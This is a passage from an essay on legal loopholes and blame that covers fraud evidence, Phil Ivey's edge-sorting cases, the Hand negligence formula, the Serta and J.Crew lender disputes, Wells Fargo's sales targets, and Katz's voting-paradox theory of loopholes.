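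Buell calls such evidence "badges of guilt" and traces it back to Twyne's Case of 1601. A debtor named Pierce owed Twyne £400 and another man £200. While the other man was suing him, Pierce secretly signed over all his goods to Twyne. A statute of 1571 cancelled transfers meant to cheat creditors but spared those made in good faith and for something of value. Twyne relied on this exception because Pierce did owe him the money. The judges still found fraud, partly because Pierce had kept the goods and carried on shearing the sheep and marking them as his own. The deed also included a statement that he had made the gift honestly and in good faith, and the judges found this unusual clause suspicious.

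Pierce's deed was an early sham, a document describing an arrangement the parties do not intend to follow. Modern shams include backdated contracts and invoices for work that nobody did. A sham is usually better evidence than secrecy, since people have many innocent reasons to keep their affairs private but very few to write down something false. It may also mean that the exploiter broke the rule rather than used a loophole in it.

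Ignoring advice can show knowledge too. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns and said he believed wages were not income. A lawyer had told him that courts rejected this argument as frivolous, and judges had dismissed his own challenges to the income tax. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of the tax code was a defence even if it was unreasonable, but that jurors could take such warnings into account when deciding whether he was sincere. A second jury convicted him. How much weight a warning deserves depends on what the lawyer said. Advice that a court might conceivably disagree is much weaker evidence that the client knew of a problem than advice that the scheme will work only if nobody asks about it.

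Buell considers two justifications for relying on this evidence. The first is that the defendant's beliefs could help judges find out what a particular trade regards as acceptable. Judges often don't know this, and conduct that would be normal for a used-car dealer might be blatant fraud by a company director. But a defendant can easily be wrong about what everyone else accepts. Buell prefers the second justification, which is that someone who deceives people in a new and harmful way, knowing that prevailing norms reject it, is as blameworthy as someone who commits a fraud that courts already recognise.

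He admits that the method can be wrong in both directions. The chief executive might have wanted to hide her finances from her husband during their divorce. A callous person may hide nothing because it never occurs to him that anyone could object. Concealment is therefore a reason to blame the haulier more, but tipping out the bins in full view of the clerk does not prove him innocent.

### Research, advice and fair notice

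Knowing about a gap is not a crime. Journalists and tax inspectors look for gaps for a living, and a haulier who reports one to the council knows as much as one who exploits it. This is consistent with Buell's account of fraud, which requires deception that causes or threatens harm as well as knowledge. Knowledge therefore affects how much to blame someone for what he did.

Careful people also consult lawyers, so a consultation alone doesn't show guilt. What the client asked and disclosed matters more. American courts generally accept a lawyer's advice as evidence of good faith only if the client gave the lawyer all the important facts and then followed the advice. Someone who consults five lawyers and relies on the only favourable opinion still knows that the other four thought he was wrong.

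Kahan is more suspicious of legal research, and he argues from incentives. The usual reason for refusing to excuse ignorance of the law is that the refusal makes people learn it. New York's highest court gave this reason when it rejected the defence of Julio Marrero, the prison guard with the handgun. Kahan replies that people would do more research if courts excused reasonable mistakes.

An invented example shows why. A manufacturer is considering selling a slightly altered version of a banned drug. He will earn 40,000 euros if this is lawful. If it is not, he will lose those earnings and pay a fine of 100,000 euros. He thinks the chances are even, so without more information he stays out. A lawyer's opinion is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and it is right four times out of five. If courts punish every mistake, acting on a favourable opinion is worth an average of 0.8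 × 40,000 − 0.2 × 100,000 = 12,000 euros. Only half of opinions are favourable, so ordering one is worth 6,000 euros to him. If courts excuse reasonable mistakes and only take back his earnings, acting on a favourable opinion is worth 0.8 × 40,000 = 32,000 euros, and ordering one is worth 16,000. If the lawyer charges 10,000 euros, he orders the opinion only under the more forgiving rule.

Kahan concludes that refusing the excuse makes sense only if courts want to discourage this kind of research. Buell quotes another essay in which Kahan describes loophole users as "searching out means of violating the moral rights of others with impunity". But people usually disagree about whether loophole users are violating anyone's rights. The same incentives apply to a charity that wants to give medicine to poor patients but isn't sure whether it needs a licence, so a harsh rule discourages it from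 hiring a lawyer too.

Kahan's approach separates the charity from the manufacturer by their character. In *Reply*, Kahan (1998) says that courts excuse a mistaken offender only when the mistake counters the inference that he has failed to absorb society's moral norms. Ordinary people seem to have similar instincts. In four studies reported in *Morality Influences How People Apply the Ignorance of the Law Defense*, Alter, Kernochan and Darley found that participants gave no leniency for ignorance to defendants whose conduct they considered immoral.

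A harder objection to answer is that punishing people for their attitude threatens legality, the principle that the state must tell people in advance what it forbids and must not enforce its laws arbitrarily. In 1985 Judge Wilkinson of a US federal appeals court refused to uphold convictions for tax evasion because the tax questions were new and the law gave no clear guidance on them. The government could not use a criminal trial to settle what the defendants had owed.

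Buell answers that a person who knows others will condemn his conduct has had a real warning. Badges of guilt also date from the time of the conduct, which offers some protection against hindsight. He mentions a defence lawyer in a case about KPMG's tax shelters who complained that prosecutors were looking at the late 1990s with "2005 eyes". A prosecutor could fairly answer that complaint with a note from 1998 telling staff to keep quiet.

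Expecting disapproval is different from knowing that something is illegal. The magazine publishers in Knuller must have known that many people disapproved of their advertisements, but that was a poor reason to convict them. Buell limits this danger by also requiring harmful deception, and he warns that writing consciousness of wrongdoing into the definition of fraud might be perilous. Within those limits, consciousness of wrongdoing helps decide which deceivers deserve punishment, but it cannot create an offence by itself. The haulier's neighbours are freer than a prosecutor to judge him on this basis, because their disapproval cannot send him to prison.

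### Whom the exploiter wrongs when the law is silent

Knowing what would follow from an act makes an exploiter blameworthy only if there was something wrong with the act or its results. If the haulier knew that the council would be annoyed, for example, he is to blame only if what annoyed it was wrong.

He may have taken advantage of other people's restraint. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people limit their own freedom under shared rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Suppose the city set aside 100,000 euros for the bounty, enough for 50,000 kg. The haulier takes 80,000 euros, and volunteers who turn up in June find that the fund has run out. If every haulier in town had done the same, the money would have run out on the first morning, so his plan depended on the others holding back. The other hauliers have a good complaint if they saw the gap and left it alone for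 the sake of the parks, but if they never noticed it, he was only quicker than they were.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind, saying that people cannot put you under an obligation by giving you benefits you never asked for. He imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over loudspeakers and then expect you to give up a day when your turn comes. His objection gives little defence to the haulier, who, unlike someone who only overhears the music, drove to the depot and asked for the money.

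A breach of trust is a different wrong. Buell describes a seller who knows that everyone in his trade discloses a certain defect. When he keeps quiet, the buyer assumes there is no defect. The seller has said nothing false, but he has used the buyer's confidence in the custom to deceive him. Buell also quotes Swift's Lilliputians, who considered fraud worse than theft because careful people can guard their goods against thieves, while honesty "has no fence against superior cunning". An employer who trusts her staff gives them looser instructions than she would give strangers, and an employee who exploits the looseness leaves her worse off for having trusted him. The haulier has no such duty to the city unless he is its contractor.

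The exploiter may also have harmed people who had no part in writing the rule, such as the residents who paid for the bounty. They have a complaint against him even if they have no relationship with him, and it gets stronger as the amount of money grows.

Suppose a rich businesswoman pays for the whole bounty herself and has promised nobody anything. If the haulier empties her fund, she is the only loser, so the complaint about third parties disappears. The complaint about free-riding mostly disappears too, but it can return if an offer survives only because most people don't abuse it. For example, suppose a shop takes back any dress within thirty days, and a customer wears one to a wedding and then returns it. The shop bears the immediate loss, but if enough customers did this, the shop would end the policy for everyone. The complaint about breach of trust keeps its full force, because the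 person who wrote the rule may be the same person who trusted the exploiter.

If he was a stranger to her, the businesswoman can only complain that he took advantage of her mistake. Courts sometimes accept this complaint. In Hartog v Colin & Shields, an English case from 1939, sellers offered 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece, which cut the total price to about a third of what they intended. The buyers accepted and sued when the skins did not arrive, but lost because the judge found that they had known about the mistake. Those sellers had written the wrong words. Courts are much less willing to help someone like the businesswoman, who wrote the words she intended but misjudged what people would do with them.

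### Phil Ivey and the turned cards

A casino writes the rules of its own games, has the resources to write them carefully, and is normally the only loser when a player gets around them. In August 2012 the American professional gambler Phil Ivey played Punto Banco, a version of baccarat that depends on chance, over two days at the London casino Crockfords. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd*, he won £7.7 million by edge-sorting, spotting small differences in the pattern on the backs of the cards and using them to improve the odds.

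On these cards, one long edge looked slightly different from the other. The most valuable cards in Punto Banco are the sevens, eights and nines. Ivey's companion asked the croupier to turn those cards around as they came out, and Ivey let the croupier believe he was superstitious. Ivey never touched a card himself, but he asked for a shuffling machine, which left each card pointing the way the croupier had turned it. When the casino used the same packs again, he could tell before betting whether the next card was a high one. The house normally has an advantage of a little over 1%, but knowing the first card could give Ivey an advantage of about 6.5%.

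Crockfords returned Ivey's stake but refused to pay his winnings, so he sued. The legal blog obiterj (2017) notes that he openly admitted edge-sorting but did not think it was cheating. The trial judge believed he was sincere but still ruled that he had cheated. On appeal, Lady Justice Arden (2016), in *Phillip Ivey v Genting Casinos UK Limited*, asked whether edge-sorting was legitimate play or cheating, and the Court of Appeal ruled against him by a majority. Kingsley Napley (2017), the casino's solicitors, reported that all five Supreme Court justices also ruled against him in October 2017.

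Lord Hughes, who wrote the judgment, reasoned that Punto Banco depends on cards being dealt in random order. If Ivey had secretly rearranged the cards himself, everyone would have called it cheating, and he had achieved the same result by tricking the croupier into doing it. Lord Hughes allowed that a player who merely noticed that the cards had different backs and took advantage of it might not be cheating, but Ivey had created the advantage he exploited.

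His sincerity did not help because the court held that a player can cheat without being dishonest. Since a 1982 case called Ghosh, English jurors had asked whether ordinary people would consider the conduct dishonest and then whether the defendant realised that they would. The Law Gazette reported that the court also rejected the second question. Jurors still have to establish what the defendant believed about the facts. A visitor from a country with free buses is honest if he gets off without paying because he thinks the ride is free, but a man who knows he owes the fare is dishonest even if he sees nothing wrong in dodging it.

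That seems right for blame as well, since otherwise people with low standards could excuse themselves by citing them. It also shows how to interpret concealment by someone who feels no guilt. Gamblers routinely hide things from each other, and a poker player who bluffs does not think he is doing wrong. Ivey's story about superstition shows only that he expected the casino to stop him if it understood what he was doing. When he learned that the casino was going to change the cards, he covered his tracks by asking for some to be turned at random, then stopped playing. Together with the trick on the croupier, that is enough to blame him, though not very severely, since the only loser was a business that takes gamblers' money at odds that favour it.

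Ivey had used the same method that year at the Borgata casino in Atlantic City, winning about $9.6 million at baccarat. The Borgata had already paid him, so it sued to get the money back. In 2016 Noel Hillman, a federal judge in New Jersey, rejected the casino's fraud claim but held that Ivey and his companion had broken their contract, which required both sides to obey the state's gambling law. By having the cards turned, they had in effect played with marked cards, which that law forbids. Hillman ordered them to return $10.13 million, including about $500,000 Ivey had won at craps, but refused to add the profit the casino said it would have made from a fair game. The parties settled in 2020 during an appeal and did not disclose the terms. Ivey had nothing to repay Crockfords because it had never paid him his winnings.

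### Facts that change the haulier's fault

Suppose the poster did say "Help us clean our parks", so the haulier's claim to rely on its wording is already weak. How much he is to blame would still depend on several other facts.

- He is more to blame if he read the heading and understood it. If he saw only the price in a newspaper listing that left the heading out, he may not be to blame at all.
- If he rang the council, explained that the rubbish came from private bins and got a clear yes, he has little to answer for. If he told his drivers to avoid the clerk who asks questions, he knew what the council would have said.
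- A lawyer's opinion that the wording covers bins helps him a little, provided he showed the lawyer the whole poster. It does not answer the residents, since they are not complaining about the wording.
- Writing "park litter" on the delivery notes would be fraud.
- He is more to blame if he empties the bins in the park at night and collects the rubbish in the morning. Like Ivey, he would then be arranging the facts to fit the rule, and he would have made the parks dirtier in the meantime.
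- One load of 400 kg costs the city 800 euros. Taking 80,000 when he knows that the fund holds 100,000 is much worse, because he can work out that the volunteers will get little or nothing.
- If he is the city's contractor, he has broken its trust as well, even if no resident has lost a cent.

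## Judging the care the rule-maker took

The council may have been careless even if the haulier deserves every complaint against him. It chose the wording of the bounty and had time to think before the posters went up. It deserves some blame if it could have foreseen a delivery like his and taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It deserves more if somebody warned it, and more still if it knew about the gap and left it open without a good reason.

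Lawyers judge a person accused of carelessness against a standard of care, which is the set of precautions a reasonable person in the same role would take. A city with a legal department has to meet a higher standard than three neighbours who offer children 2 euros for every bag of litter.

### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, the judge who ruled against Mrs Gregory, gave the best-known test of carelessness in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). One afternoon in January 1944, two men from a tug retied the ropes of the barge Anna C at a Manhattan pier. The ropes failed, and six barges drifted down the river. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her near the bottom, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, her attendant, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier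 and later made up a story to explain why.

Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the harm if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if he skips a precaution for which B is less than P × L.

Suppose a spot check at the depot would have cost 3,000 euros and stopped the haulier, and the council should have put the chance of such gaming at 20%. The possible loss is 80,000 euros, so P × L is 0.2 × 80,000 = 16,000 euros. The check would have cost much less than that, so the council was careless to skip it. If the check had cost 30,000 euros, skipping it would have been reasonable, even though the city went on to lose 80,000.

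The council needs only a rough estimate of P, the chance of gaming. The cheap check is worth buying if P is above 3,000 ÷ 80,000, or 3.75%, and the expensive one if P is above 37.5%. A warning can therefore change which check is worth buying. If a clerk reports in March that hauliers keep ringing to ask about private bins, P might rise to 50%. P × L would then be 40,000 euros, and the council should pay for even the expensive check or withdraw the offer.

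Few precautions work every time, and one can make another unnecessary. A check that catches three hauliers in four saves an average of 12,000 euros rather than 16,000. If the council adds "from our public parks" to the poster and this alone cuts the chance of gaming to 3%, the expected loss falls to 2,400 euros, and the 3,000-euro check would cost more than it could save.

### What the formula leaves out

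Adding those words would have been very easy, but only for someone who already knew which words to add. When the council wrote the offer, private bins were one of many possible problems. People might also have brought rubble, wet cardboard or rubbish from the next town. A fair figure for B includes the effort of looking for all these gaps, since the council could not know in advance which one would matter.

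B also has to include the trouble a precaution causes honest people. Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he required an attendant only during daylight working hours. If the council made volunteers prove where they found every bottle, many would stay at home, and the parks would be dirtier than before the check.

The formula counts every euro equally, whoever loses it. But a council that skips a check to save 3,000 euros may be saving its own staff budget while risking residents' money. The kind of loss can matter too. The Anna C's flour was lost in the river, whereas the haulier now has the 80,000 euros. An economist adding up the losses to society might therefore count only the haulier's diesel, his wasted time and the litter still in the parks. Residents have still lost the money, so anyone using the formula has to decide first whose losses to count.

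The test also doesn't measure how much someone is to blame. A council that miscounted its likely deliveries and one that ignored the clerk because nobody liked him may fail the test by the same amount, but the second deserves more blame.

Custom also bears on whether a rule-maker took enough care, but it does not always settle the question. Hand left open whether barges needed attendants at night, and suggested that any custom of the harbour should decide the matter. But he also cited an 1843 ruling against the owners of a schooner left with no one aboard, even though this was the custom in Provincetown Harbor. Showing that every other city used the same poster would help the council somewhat, but less if those cities had been losing money to hauliers for years.

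Hand held that the barge owner could not rely on everyone else being careful, because crews were constantly moving barges around the wartime harbour and someone was likely to do the job badly. A rule-maker who offers money to strangers should similarly expect some of them to look for the easiest way to earn it. But the owner's lapse did not clear the men who had set the barge adrift, and he still recovered all his losses from the collision and two thirds of those from the sinking.

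### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

In Houghton v Trafalgar Insurance (1954), a car with five seats was in a crash while carrying six people. The insurer refused to pay because its policy excluded cars carrying a "load" greater than they were built for. The English Court of Appeal thought it far from clear that passengers were a load, and ruled for the driver.

The court applied contra proferentem, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". Under this rule, if a contract term remains ambiguous after ordinary interpretation, a court chooses the reading less favourable to the party who drafted it.

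Only the insurer could have changed the policy, and adding "or passengers" would have taken a minute. It makes sense to make whoever can most easily fix vague wording bear the loss it causes, which is close to Hand's reasoning. The rule also removes an incentive to be vague on purpose. Without it, an insurer could sell policies on a broad reading of a word and then refuse claims on a narrow one.

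These reasons are weaker when both parties are experts. If two companies' lawyers have exchanged drafts for a month, it may be impossible to tell who wrote a clause, and either side could have asked for a definition or charged more for accepting the risk. In Persimmon Homes v Ove Arup, a 2017 case about a building contract, the English Court of Appeal said that contra proferentem now has a very limited role in commercial contracts between parties of equal bargaining power.

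The haulier is more like the driver, since he had no part in writing the poster. The rule would help him if he honestly didn't know whether "rubbish" included the contents of private bins, but much less if he knew what the council meant, because he would then be relying on a doubt he did not have. The rule also addresses only unclear words, and much careless drafting is clear but unwise.

### J.Crew and the brands

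Large commercial lenders are among the most expert rule-makers, yet borrowers have found expensive gaps in their contracts. These lenders often share a single loan to a company. A "first-lien" loan gives them the first claim on the company's assets if it fails to pay. Since 2016, several dozen struggling companies have claimed a right to put new debt ahead of such loans without asking all the lenders.

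The clothing company J.Crew did this in a deal it began in December 2016. Its loan contract allowed it to own "unrestricted" subsidiaries, which the lenders' restrictions did not bind. J.Crew moved its brands into one of these, so the lenders lost their claim on the brands. It then used the brands to back new notes, which it exchanged for older, unsecured notes that were about to fall due. This moved the holders of the unsecured notes from behind the first-lien lenders to ahead of them. People in the market call this a dropdown.

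A reader who checked a loan contract's clauses one at a time could easily have missed the danger of combining them. CreditSights' *LME Webinar Episode 2 Drop Downs* (2025) describes two such clauses. One lets a company invest without limit in its restricted subsidiaries, which the contract binds. The other, now known as the J.Crew trapdoor, lets some of those subsidiaries pass on whatever they have received. Together, they may let the company move unlimited value to an unrestricted subsidiary, beyond the lenders' reach.

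iHeart Media and Claire's Stores had used unrestricted subsidiaries against their bondholders in the year before J.Crew's deal, so an unusually alert lender might have seen it coming. A lender who signed the same terms in 2018 had far less excuse. Neiman Marcus used an unrestricted subsidiary to take collateral from its lenders that year, Revlon followed in 2019, and five well-known companies carried out dropdowns in the second quarter of 2020.

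### Serta and the undefined phrase

The mattress company Serta Simmons used a different method in June 2020. Judge Oldham (2024) described it in his opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, L.L.C*. Serta's 2016 loan contract required it to share repayments among its first-lien lenders in proportion to what it owed them, and the lenders could change this only by unanimous agreement. Two exceptions allowed Serta to buy back loans from individual lenders, either through an auction open to all of them or through "open market purchases".

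Serta made a private deal with lenders who held a bare majority of the first-lien debt. They lent it another $200 million and, in what is known as an uptier, exchanged about $1.2 billion of their old loans for $875 million of new debt that ranked ahead of everyone else's. The two sides called one of their contracts the "Open Market Purchase and Cashless Exchange Agreement", and Serta promised to cover the lenders' losses if anyone sued. According to Mayer Brown's *Serta Simmons Bedding* (2026), the lenders outside the deal held about $895 million of first-lien loans, and nobody invited them to join.

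The 2016 contract set out the auction procedure at length but never defined an open market purchase. Oldham called this a "deafening silence". Contra proferentem would have been little help, because lenders on both sides of the dispute benefited from the same contract and neither group had imposed it on the other. A bankruptcy judge had found the phrase clear and approved the deal, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling on 31 December 2024. It found the phrase ambiguous and used industry sources to interpret it as a purchase on a market "generally open to participation by various buyers and sellers". Serta should have gone to the secondary market, where investors trade such loans.

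The appeals court left the question of breach to the bankruptcy court but thought the excluded lenders had a "strong case", according to Jones Day's *Houston Bankruptcy Court Holds Participating Lenders Liable for Approximately $400 Million* (2026). On 7 July 2026 the bankruptcy court found that the participating lenders had broken the sharing clause and awarded $261.13 million plus 9% annual interest, roughly $400 million in total. Serta itself was not liable because its bankruptcy plan had cancelled the claims against it.

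The participating lenders argued that the excluded lenders were equally at fault because they had proposed a dropdown of their own to Serta. The court rejected this defence. Mayer Brown reports that the court did not find the two groups equally at fault, and that Serta had opened a competitive bidding process after receiving the proposal. Still, the proposal suggests that by 2020 lenders on both sides understood what a borrower could do with a loosely written contract.

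Suppose the drafters could have defined the phrase in 2016 for $5,000 of lawyers' time. Under Hand's formula, with a loss of $261 million, they were careless unless the chance of that loss was below about one in 52,000. This test is too harsh if it leaves out the cost of finding the phrase in a long contract. But these drafters had a strong hint about where to look, because they had taken great care over one way of buying back loans and named the other in three words.

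### How lenders rewrote their contracts

For *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, Buccola and Nini (2024) read 664 loan contracts signed between January 2016 and June 2022 to study how lenders responded. Before Serta's deal, about 40% of contracts blocked an uptier, mostly by accident, because they kept an older ban on borrowers buying back their own loans from selected lenders. The figure reached about 75% within a year of the deal and more than 85% by the middle of 2022. The main addition was a clause that forbade moving a loan down the repayment order without the consent of every lender, or at least every affected lender. About 10% of contracts had this clause before Serta's deal, and about 70% had it by the end of the study period.

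Lenders mostly left the dropdown gap open. About half of the contracts allowed unrestricted subsidiaries before J.Crew's deal, and about half still did in 2022. Many lenders eventually stopped borrowers from moving important intellectual property, such as brands, into those subsidiaries, but this protection became common only after the burst of dropdowns in 2020.

Buccola and Nini think these lenders had a good reason to leave a known gap open, which would otherwise look careless. An unrestricted subsidiary can help a company finance a fast-growing business separately, and lenders can charge for the extra risk. Buccola and Nini also doubt that lenders were simply slow, since contracts in the same market changed within a year of Serta's deal.

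That is a good argument against inattention but a weaker one against bargaining power. Buccola and Nini found that contracts with companies owned by private equity firms were 28.7 percentage points less likely to block dropdowns, after allowing for loan size and other differences. Private equity owners may have more use for the flexibility, or may just be better at insisting on it.

Someone judging an open gap also has to check whether another clause covers it. An uptier requires both a buy-back exchange and permission to push the other lenders down the queue, so a contract that reliably withholds that permission can leave buy-backs alone. The law firm Cahill observed that lenders writing new contracts in 2025 had generally made no effort to limit these exchanges. Even after Serta, that is not necessarily reckless.

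### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The lending banks did not pay J.Crew to look for gaps, but the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded its branch staff for opening accounts and threatened to dismiss those who opened too few. Its managers wanted each household to have eight of the bank's products and promoted this goal with the slogan "Eight is great".

An employee could meet the target by persuading customers to open savings accounts they would never use. This loophole did nothing for the bank's business. Many employees went further and committed fraud by opening accounts without asking the customer, sometimes with forged signatures. People inside the bank called such practices "gaming".

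In 2004, internal investigators at Wells Fargo wrote a memo about employees "gaming" the bank's sales goals. They counted 63 cases in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004, according to a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors. The investigators suggested reducing or dropping the goals, but the bank kept them until 2016.

Over about five years, Wells Fargo dismissed some 5,300 employees, most of them in junior jobs, for improper sales practices. Two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million on the bank in September 2016, and in February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. A federal banking regulator announced in January 2020 that John Stumpf, the former chief executive, would pay $17.5 million and never work in banking again. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, agreed to pay $17 million in 2023.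 She also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Employees who forged signatures knew it was wrong, and fear of losing their jobs is at best a partial excuse. But the senior managers fail every test of care that applied to the council. Their own investigators had told them about the gaming and suggested a remedy that would have cost little compared with the eventual penalties. Even without the memo, 5,300 dismissals, about a thousand a year for much the same misconduct, should have led them to examine the rule rather than treat each case as one bad employee.

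Many tellers lost their jobs years before any senior executive paid a fine, although only the executives could have changed the targets.

### Rules that reward the people who follow them

The unused savings accounts are better evidence than the forged signatures that the sales target was a bad rule. Almost any rule gives dishonest people some reason to cheat, but this target gave even honest employees who followed every instruction a reason to sell accounts that went unused.

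In *Loopholes in moralities*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (1992) uses this kind of failure to test entire moral codes. He imagines people who fully accept and always obey a code, and asks what it gives them an incentive to do. If it encourages them to bring about results that are regrettable by its own standards, it contains a loophole and needs changing. Because the test uses the code's own standards, critics don't have to bring in outside values.

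One of his examples is a code that forbids you to carry out a harmful policy yourself but allows a loyal agent to carry it out for you without anyone doing wrong. Suppose a landlord believes that he must not evict a sick tenant, that a property manager should do whatever is best for the owner's income, and that an owner may leave such matters to his manager. If he hires a manager who then evicts the tenant, both men have obeyed the code, but the tenant has lost its protection.

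Pogge's other example is the South African "homelands". Some moral codes demand much more economic justice within a country than between countries. Anyone who accepts such a code can reduce what he owes poor people by drawing a border around them. The apartheid government declared several black homelands independent and treated their people as foreigners, although no other country recognised the new states.

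Pogge admits that his constraint on acceptable moralities is surprisingly strong, and it may be too strong. Most people think that parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers. A rich man who accepts this could have a child partly to reduce what he ought to give to charity. That might be regrettable, but few people would abolish parents' special duties to prevent it.

The test is easier to accept for targets and bounties, which people design for a purpose and can replace. The rubbish bounty fails it, because a law-abiding haulier who follows the offer as worded earns far more from private bins than from an afternoon in the park. But a defective rule does not prove that its author was careless, since there may have been no better wording.

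### When the exploiter helped to write the rule

Sometimes the person who benefits from a gap also put it there. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House committee's bill on derivatives trading reflected recommendations from Citigroup. The bill would exempt Citigroup and other banks from part of the rules. Congress passed a similar exemption the following year.

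In the same year, the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found a subtler arrangement, in which the four largest accountancy firms lent staff to the Treasury to advise on tax laws. KPMG staff had advised on the patent box, a lower tax rate on profits from inventions, and the firm then produced a brochure called "Patent Box: what's in it for you". The firms replied that their staff supplied technical knowledge and did not make policy. Like the pension deduction, the patent box was a tax break that Parliament intended, and a drafter with no practical experience might well have written a worse law. The danger is that an adviser who notices a gap has a reason not to mention it.

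An exploiter who helped with the drafting loses most of his defences. He can't say that only the rule-maker could fix the wording, or that he had to guess its purpose. The reasoning behind contra proferentem now counts against him, since he could have made the words clear. This applies to some private equity firms, because their lawyers often write the first draft of a loan contract.

A rule-maker can share the blame even when the exploiter helped write the rule. Suppose the haulier sat on the council's advisory panel and persuaded it to delete "from our public parks" by arguing that shorter posters work better. If he hid the fact that he emptied private bins for a living, he deceived the council, and most of the blame is his. If everyone on the panel knew about his work, somebody should have asked how much rubbish he planned to bring.

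## Loopholes that no drafting could have closed

The council might say that better wording would only have moved the problem, because a haulier who can't bring private bins will look for another loophole. If every rule has gaps, perhaps nobody is at fault for leaving one or for using it. Leo Katz, a legal theorist who rejects the usual explanation of loopholes, has defended much of this argument. Computer scientists have proved something similar about the rewards they give to AI systems.

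### Katz's counterexamples

The usual explanation of loopholes is that a rule's text doesn't match its purpose. Katz calls this the mismatch theory and gives three counterexamples in *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*.

The first examples come from religion. Jesuits advised a man whose faith forbade duelling to tell his opponent where he would be walking. If the opponent turned up ready to fight, the man would only be defending himself. A lender who may not charge interest can buy an object from the borrower, who agrees to buy it back later at a higher price. People who use these devices are often devout and don't think God drafted his commandments badly.

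Katz's second example comes from a dictatorship. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the Solidarity trade union by strolling through town during the official news broadcast with their hats on backwards. A government that ignores the rule of law could have punished them whatever its statutes said, so we would not expect a gap in the text to protect them. His third example is his own conscience. He feels better about misleading someone than about lying, although no legislature wrote the rule he is getting around.

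A defender of the mismatch theory can answer all three examples. The believer may think God meant to allow the exception, which would make it more like a pension deduction than a loophole. The Polish police had to distinguish protesters from people out for a walk, and arresting people for their hats would have looked ridiculous. A child who learns "don't lie" may learn a rule whose wording is narrower than its purpose. The examples show that people look for ways around rules even when they don't think anyone made a drafting mistake, but not that such mistakes are rare, and the rubbish bounty is a plain case of one. Katz and Sandroni later described their theory as complementing the usual account, which is more modest than Katz's earlier claim that most loopholes have nothing to do with that account.

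### A killer amendment

Katz bases his own explanation on voting. In *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, he discusses the killer amendment, a change that a majority supports but that makes the whole bill fail. Some people believe that opponents of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 added its ban on sex discrimination to defeat the bill, though historians dispute this and the Act passed anyway.

Suppose three councillors are deciding whether the depot should check where rubbish comes from. At present it checks nothing, and Brandt proposes spot checks.

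| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | Check every load | Spot checks | No checks |
| Brandt | Spot checks | No checks | Check every load |
| Costa | No checks | Check every load | Spot checks |

Spot checks would beat no checks by two votes to one in a straight vote. Costa therefore moves an amendment to check every load. He and Adler both prefer that to spot checks, so the amendment passes. The council then votes on the amended proposal, and Brandt joins Costa in defeating it. The depot still checks nothing, although a majority would have preferred spot checks. Costa broke no rule and voted for the option he preferred each time. Adler could have stopped him only by voting against her first choice in the first round. The example is modelled on one in Katz's book, retold in *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes*, in which a law professor defeats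 a fine for late marking by getting his colleagues to raise it.

The council's majority preferences form a cycle. Majorities prefer checking every load to spot checks, spot checks to no checks, and no checks to checking every load. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting system would not remove this kind of difficulty. He showed that no method can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. And no voter may be a dictator whose preferences always decide the result.

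His theorem proves that any method will fail for some set of rankings, but not how often. If Costa had ranked checking every load last, spot checks would have beaten both alternatives and the order of the votes would not have mattered. In *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, a review of Katz's book, Levmore says political scientists disagree about whether circles are rare or only look rare.

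### Principles as voters

Katz extends the argument to law by treating the principles behind a legal rule as voters. The law of self-defence, for example, has to respect a person's right to resist an attack, but it is also meant to prevent disproportionate force. If a man can only kill his attacker or be killed, he may lawfully do either. If he can also retreat safely, many legal systems forbid him to kill. *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* describes an imaginary avenger, Samson, who tracks down the men who assaulted his family, provokes them into attacking him in a park at night, and kills one of them. Samson changed the result by making sure he had no chance to retreat, whereas Costa did so by adding an option.

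Levmore points out that a single decision-maker weighing principles can give each option points, which a group of voters cannot do in the same way. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that work from rankings, so a city that puts a value in euros on clean parks, honest collectors' time and the cost of checks can add these up without its preferences forming a cycle. Another reviewer, the law professor Peter Huang (2013), complains that Katz's book never states exactly how Arrow's theorem is connected to loopholes.

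Katz nevertheless concludes that a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more criticism than a shrewd parliamentarian, who in his view deserves none. Huang quotes his remark that criticising such lawyers is like calling a chess player unethical "for making a strategic sacrifice". Costa could say that spot checks were no more what the council really wanted than any other option, since a majority preferred checking every load.

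### The proof by Katz and Sandroni

Katz and the economist Alvaro Sandroni later gave formal proofs. They model the law as a function that takes any set of options a person might face, drawn from a finite list, and marks at least one option in that set as legal. A person can manipulate the law by contraction if removing some options makes an illegal one legal while at least one previously legal option is still available. He can manipulate it by expansion if adding options makes an illegal one legal.

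The argument starts from a result by the economist Amartya Sen. A legal system is safe from both methods only if it works as if it ranked every possible act and always required people to choose the highest-ranked one available. If several acts tie for first, people may choose any of them.

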